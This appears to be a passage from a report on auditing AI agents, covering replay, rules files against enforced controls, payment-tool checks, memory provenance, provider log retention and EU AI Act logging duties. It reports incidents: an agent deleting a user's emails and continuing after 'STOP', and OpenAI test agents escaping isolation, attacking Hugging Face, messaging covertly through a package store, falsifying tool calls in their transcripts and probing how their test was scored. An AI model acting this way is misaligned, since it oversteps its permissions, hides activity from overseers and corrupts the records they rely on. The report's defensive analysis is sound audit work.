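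A rerun can reveal state that the log missed if both runs use deterministic serving and the same saved seed. Suppose the saved prompt says "approval: pending" and the rerun waits for approval, although the original agent paid. Something outside the saved prompt must have influenced the original run, such as vectors left in the cache after a rollback. With ordinary serving, rounding or chance could also explain the difference. A matching output is weaker evidence, because hidden state might have been present without changing the choice.

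Determinism is less useful for finding out what would have prevented a failure. To test whether the dropped ban caused Thursday's payment, the auditor would put the ban back into the prompt and run the agent again. Even if that rerun is repeatable, it shows only one possible outcome for the edited prompt. The auditor would learn more from a hundred reruns with different seeds, half with the ban and half without, using a simulated payment tool.

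## Deployed systems, incidents and record-keeping law

An auditor needs saved prompts to replay an agent's run and fields such as approvals to check it against rules. In deployed systems, whether these records are available depends largely on what the agent's tools check and store by default, and on what the company running the model lets customers see.

### Written rules and built-in controls

Claude Code reads a text file called CLAUDE.md, in which developers write instructions in ordinary prose, including security rules. These instructions influence what the model attempts. Claude Code also has built-in controls that determine what the program permits, such as a *deny* rule that blocks a command before it runs and an *ask* rule that makes the agent wait for the user's permission.

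*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) measured how many written rules have a matching control. A program found 4,661 lines with words such as "never" or "only" in 481 public files, and a language model classed 870 of them as security rules. Two security practitioners then checked a sample of 180 lines. Under the strictest standard, which required a control to cover a rule's action, target, condition and approver, 4.4 percent of the rules had a match. The figure was 14.3 percent under a looser human reading and 16.6 percent under the model's labels.

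Permission rules compare a command with a pattern, so they can't express most conditions about earlier steps. "Do not run rails credentials" has a match because a deny rule can block that exact command. There is no match for "Delete the team only after all members have shut down", since the control can't check whether they have shut down. The shop's rule against paying twice would fail for the same reason. By the model's labels, 6.9 percent of rules about authorisation and approval had a match, compared with 31.5 percent of rules about destructive commands. However, the model and a human often disagreed about which group a rule belonged to.

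Some of the other rules may still be enforced, because Yan counted only controls that need no code, which excludes guards that developers wrote as scripts. The study also didn't check whether developers had switched on the controls that do match, and the word search found only about two-thirds of the security rules in the files. Developers get no indication, when they write a rule, of whether a control could enforce it.

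A written rule can still affect what a model does. A review that Yan cites reports that removing one sentence about an agent's permitted scope raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from 0 to 17.1 percent. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares a rules file with an enforcing gate on four coding agents and concludes that the file was only advice. The experiment supports this only weakly, because the agents rarely tried to cross the boundaries, and a scripting error left the gate in place at three boundaries during runs that should have had only the file or nothing at all. The file also lowered one agent's score on hidden tests by a third.

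### What frameworks check before a payment

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the source code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent may use, but none of them, by default, checks the argument values in each call against a policy and refuses calls that violate it. For example, if an agent has a refund tool, the toolkit passes on any refund request whose amount is a valid number.

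To demonstrate this, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain carried it out on a mock payment system. But the audit covers only defaults in public code. Developers can add human approval to LangChain or LlamaIndex, Stripe customers can restrict what an API key may do, and Stripe's own servers may make further checks. The number of deployed agents that rely on the defaults is unknown.

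Mellafe Zuvic's own remedy, ScopeGate, checks each call in order:

1. The tool must appear in a policy that the model can't change.
2. Restricted arguments, such as the account number, must have permitted values.
3. A payment must be a finite amount between zero and a set ceiling.
4. If the policy requires one, the call must come with an *idempotency key*, a unique number that lets a payment service recognise a repeat of the same request.

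ScopeGate blocks the call on any failure or error. It stopped all 48 prepared attempts to get round it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that was told why each earlier call had failed. An earlier version refused amounts above the ceiling but let through the special value NaN ("not a number"), because computers treat any "greater than" comparison with NaN as false. The corrected version accepts an amount only if it is a finite number in the permitted range.

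ScopeGate alone wouldn't stop the refund agent from paying twice. Its decision procedure evaluates each call separately and confirms only that a key is present. If the harness creates a new key when the agent retries after the timeout, both $40 payments pass. The harness would have to tie the key to the approval, so that the retry carries the same key and the payment service can recognise the repeat. Checking argument values and checking state are separate protections, and the three frameworks provide neither for payments by default.

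### Memory without provenance

Research on agent memory has a similar gap. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on agents with persistent state and found that the works focus more on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing, recovering or giving it up. They describe rollback as the rarest capability. The collection is not exhaustive, so it can't show how common these features are in commercial products.

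Among other properties, they want a memory system to preserve provenance through each operation and to make rollbacks traceable. The second depends on the first. Suppose the agent picks up a false claim about refunds from a web page, and the consolidator works it into three of the agent's memories without recording the source. An auditor who later learns about the page can't tell which memories came from it. The shop can't repair the damage selectively either, because it doesn't know which entries to remove or which refunds relied on them.

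The shop could restore the whole memory to a date before the agent read the page, but it would lose everything the agent had correctly learned since. No one can reliably add the provenance afterwards, because the same sentence might have come from the page, a customer or the manager. Missing provenance also complicates deletion. If a customer asks the shop to erase her details, removing the original entry leaves any summary the agent derived from it.

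### What the model provider keeps

The shop can decide what its own memory system records, but some of the agent's state is on the model provider's servers. OpenAI's page on data controls gives these default periods for developers who use its models.

| Record | Contents | How long OpenAI keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored responses | Data from a request and its response | At least 30 days |
| Stored conversations | Messages and other items saved together | Until the customer deletes them |
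| Abuse-monitoring logs | May include prompts, responses and the results of automatic checks | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law or safety requires it |
| KV cache | Encrypted vectors on the machines that run the model | Up to 24 hours |

Approved OpenAI customers can choose "zero data retention", which keeps their content out of the abuse logs, with narrow exceptions, and turns off the storage of responses. This protects privacy, but the customer's own copy may be the only one. Even under the defaults, if a shopper disputes a refund after six weeks, OpenAI may no longer have the response and won't have the cached vectors. The shop never received the vectors, only a count of the tokens that came from the cache.

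Compacted context is partly readable. According to OpenAI's *Compact conversation*, a developer who requests compaction gets back all the user's messages, followed by a single encrypted item. The manager's ban on payments would therefore stay in the context word for word, which improves on the free-text summaries that lost such instructions in experiments. But if the agent had read the ban in a policy document, an auditor couldn't tell whether it had survived, because the customer can't read the encrypted item, as in Codex. OpenAI's guide to compaction calls the item "opaque". xAI's *Advanced API Usage* describes a similar encrypted item, which developers must send back unchanged.

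The encrypted item can also hide what the agent is able to do. If a developer adds a tool partway through a conversation, automatic compaction puts the tool's description inside the item, and the model can go on using the tool. A saved request from later in the run might then contain no readable mention of it. According to OpenAI's guide, developers can also speed up requests by dropping everything before the latest compacted item. That is safe for the audit only if the harness has already saved the older material elsewhere.

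Storing responses with OpenAI can make it harder to keep a separate copy of the reasoning. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, quotes an error message stating that encrypted reasoning is unavailable for responses that OpenAI has stored. The developer complained that this prevented conversations from resuming after 30 days.

### The deleted emails

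In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, described a failure of carried state in posts that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. She wrote that she had asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she said the agent lost her instruction as a result. A screenshot shows the agent running commands to delete old emails while she writes "Do not do that" and then "STOP OPENCLAW", and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

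The inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which an agent deleted emails only after compaction, makes Yue's explanation plausible, but it is still only her explanation, and the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page records it that way. Her posts don't include the summary that replaced her conversation, so readers can't check whether the instruction was missing. A leftover "be proactive" instruction may also have been a cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had deleted every such instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one.

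A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent continued after she told it to stop, since she sent those messages later. The harness may have held them until the model finished its current work, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. A log of the exact context at each step would show which happened. In either case, a guard that blocked every deletion until she approved it would have protected her emails, if it covered the commands the agent ran as well as any dedicated email tool.

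One report can't show how often this happens. People whose agents retain their instructions have little reason to post about it, and some whose agents lose them may never notice.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before the company knew which model was behind the attack. The company's staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine, so they used language models to reconstruct the attack. The commercial models they tried first refused to process the attack commands, so they switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run themselves. An auditor who plans to use a model to read logs should check beforehand whether the model will process them.

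The agents belonged to OpenAI and had escaped from an isolated environment where it was testing their hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. Hugging Face later published a timeline of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length. The true total may be higher, because Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered. Its staff had retrieved "some of the agent logs" from an outside server that the agents had used, and matched them with the company's own records.

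Even the recovered logs were hard to read, because the agents had encoded much of what they sent. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a simple search found only a quarter of the secrets that staff found after decoding the logs. Security software had also raised alerts during the attack, but nobody connected them in time.

Hugging Face had records of the agents' actions but not of their full reasoning. It described a single agent that was probably trying to steal the solutions to its test. *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive publicly asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces.

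The victim's logs had supported a detailed account of what happened but a poor one of who was involved and why. OpenAI gave outside investigators access to transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 of them. METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack and seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

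The agents had also carried state in a place OpenAI hadn't intended. They were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared store for software packages. An investigator therefore had to know what the others had written there to understand one agent's choices. METR notes that resetting an agent's container would have returned its memory to an earlier point but left its messages in the store.

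METR's records were incomplete too. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the records covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed the times and checked its method against 20 exact ones from OpenAI.

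More seriously, METR estimates that over 7 percent of the transcripts contained tool calls the agents had deliberately falsified, so that the command on record was not the one that ran. All the cases METR found were small trials and easy to spot, but it can't rule out subtler ones. A tamper-evident log would not have caught the falsified calls, because each entry was already false when the system recorded it. Only a separate record of what ran, such as one from the operating system, could expose the difference.

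The investigators couldn't rerun the main model to see how it would have acted in other conditions, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. Many of the transcripts in this investigation were millions of tokens long, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though it considered the agents often unreliable, and spent roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days.

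Better records might not have prevented the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 27 June its staff traced suspicious network activity to a test in which agents were using the package store to exchange messages. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 19 July, six days after the last recorded action against Hugging Face, OpenAI detected the activity that led it to the intrusion.

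The intrusion shows that agents can coordinate through state that nobody is monitoring, and that they can falsify parts of their own transcripts. It doesn't establish a failure rate for agents in ordinary use, because these agents were taking a hacking test, many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they lacked the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

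The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires some logging for systems it classes as high-risk. An agent that only handles a shop's refunds would not normally be classed as high-risk, but one that assesses customers' creditworthiness before the shop lets them pay in instalments normally would.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after the system is on the market, and to monitoring by the deployer (the organisation that uses the system). The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

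Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. OpenAI keeps stored responses for 30 days by default, so a shop that needed those responses for its logs would have to save its own copies.

None of the three articles mentions stored memory, compaction or latent state. Article 12 arguably covers a change to memory that could create a risk, such as the credit agent's consolidator turning one customer's late payment into a general warning about her postcode. A large enough change in behaviour might also count as a substantial modification. But Article 43 exempts changes to a learning system if the provider planned for them and documented them in the initial assessment, and ordinary additions to memory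 may fall under this exemption.

Record-keeping law is harder to apply to latent state. The shop doesn't control the cached vectors on OpenAI's machines. It holds the encrypted items from compaction and could keep them for six months, but a regulator could learn very little from them without the key.

The Act's logging duties were due to apply to the uses it lists as high-risk, including credit assessment, from 2 August 2026. In 2026, the EU delayed this to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

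Technical standards are meant to supply the detail that the articles leave out. The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. ISO/IEC 24970, an international project on logging in AI systems, has a general stated scope of common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events. That scope could include memory writes, but it doesn't specifically list changes to memory or latent state. A developer who wants to use the credit agent's logs to explain its decisions would be wise to record memory writes anyway.
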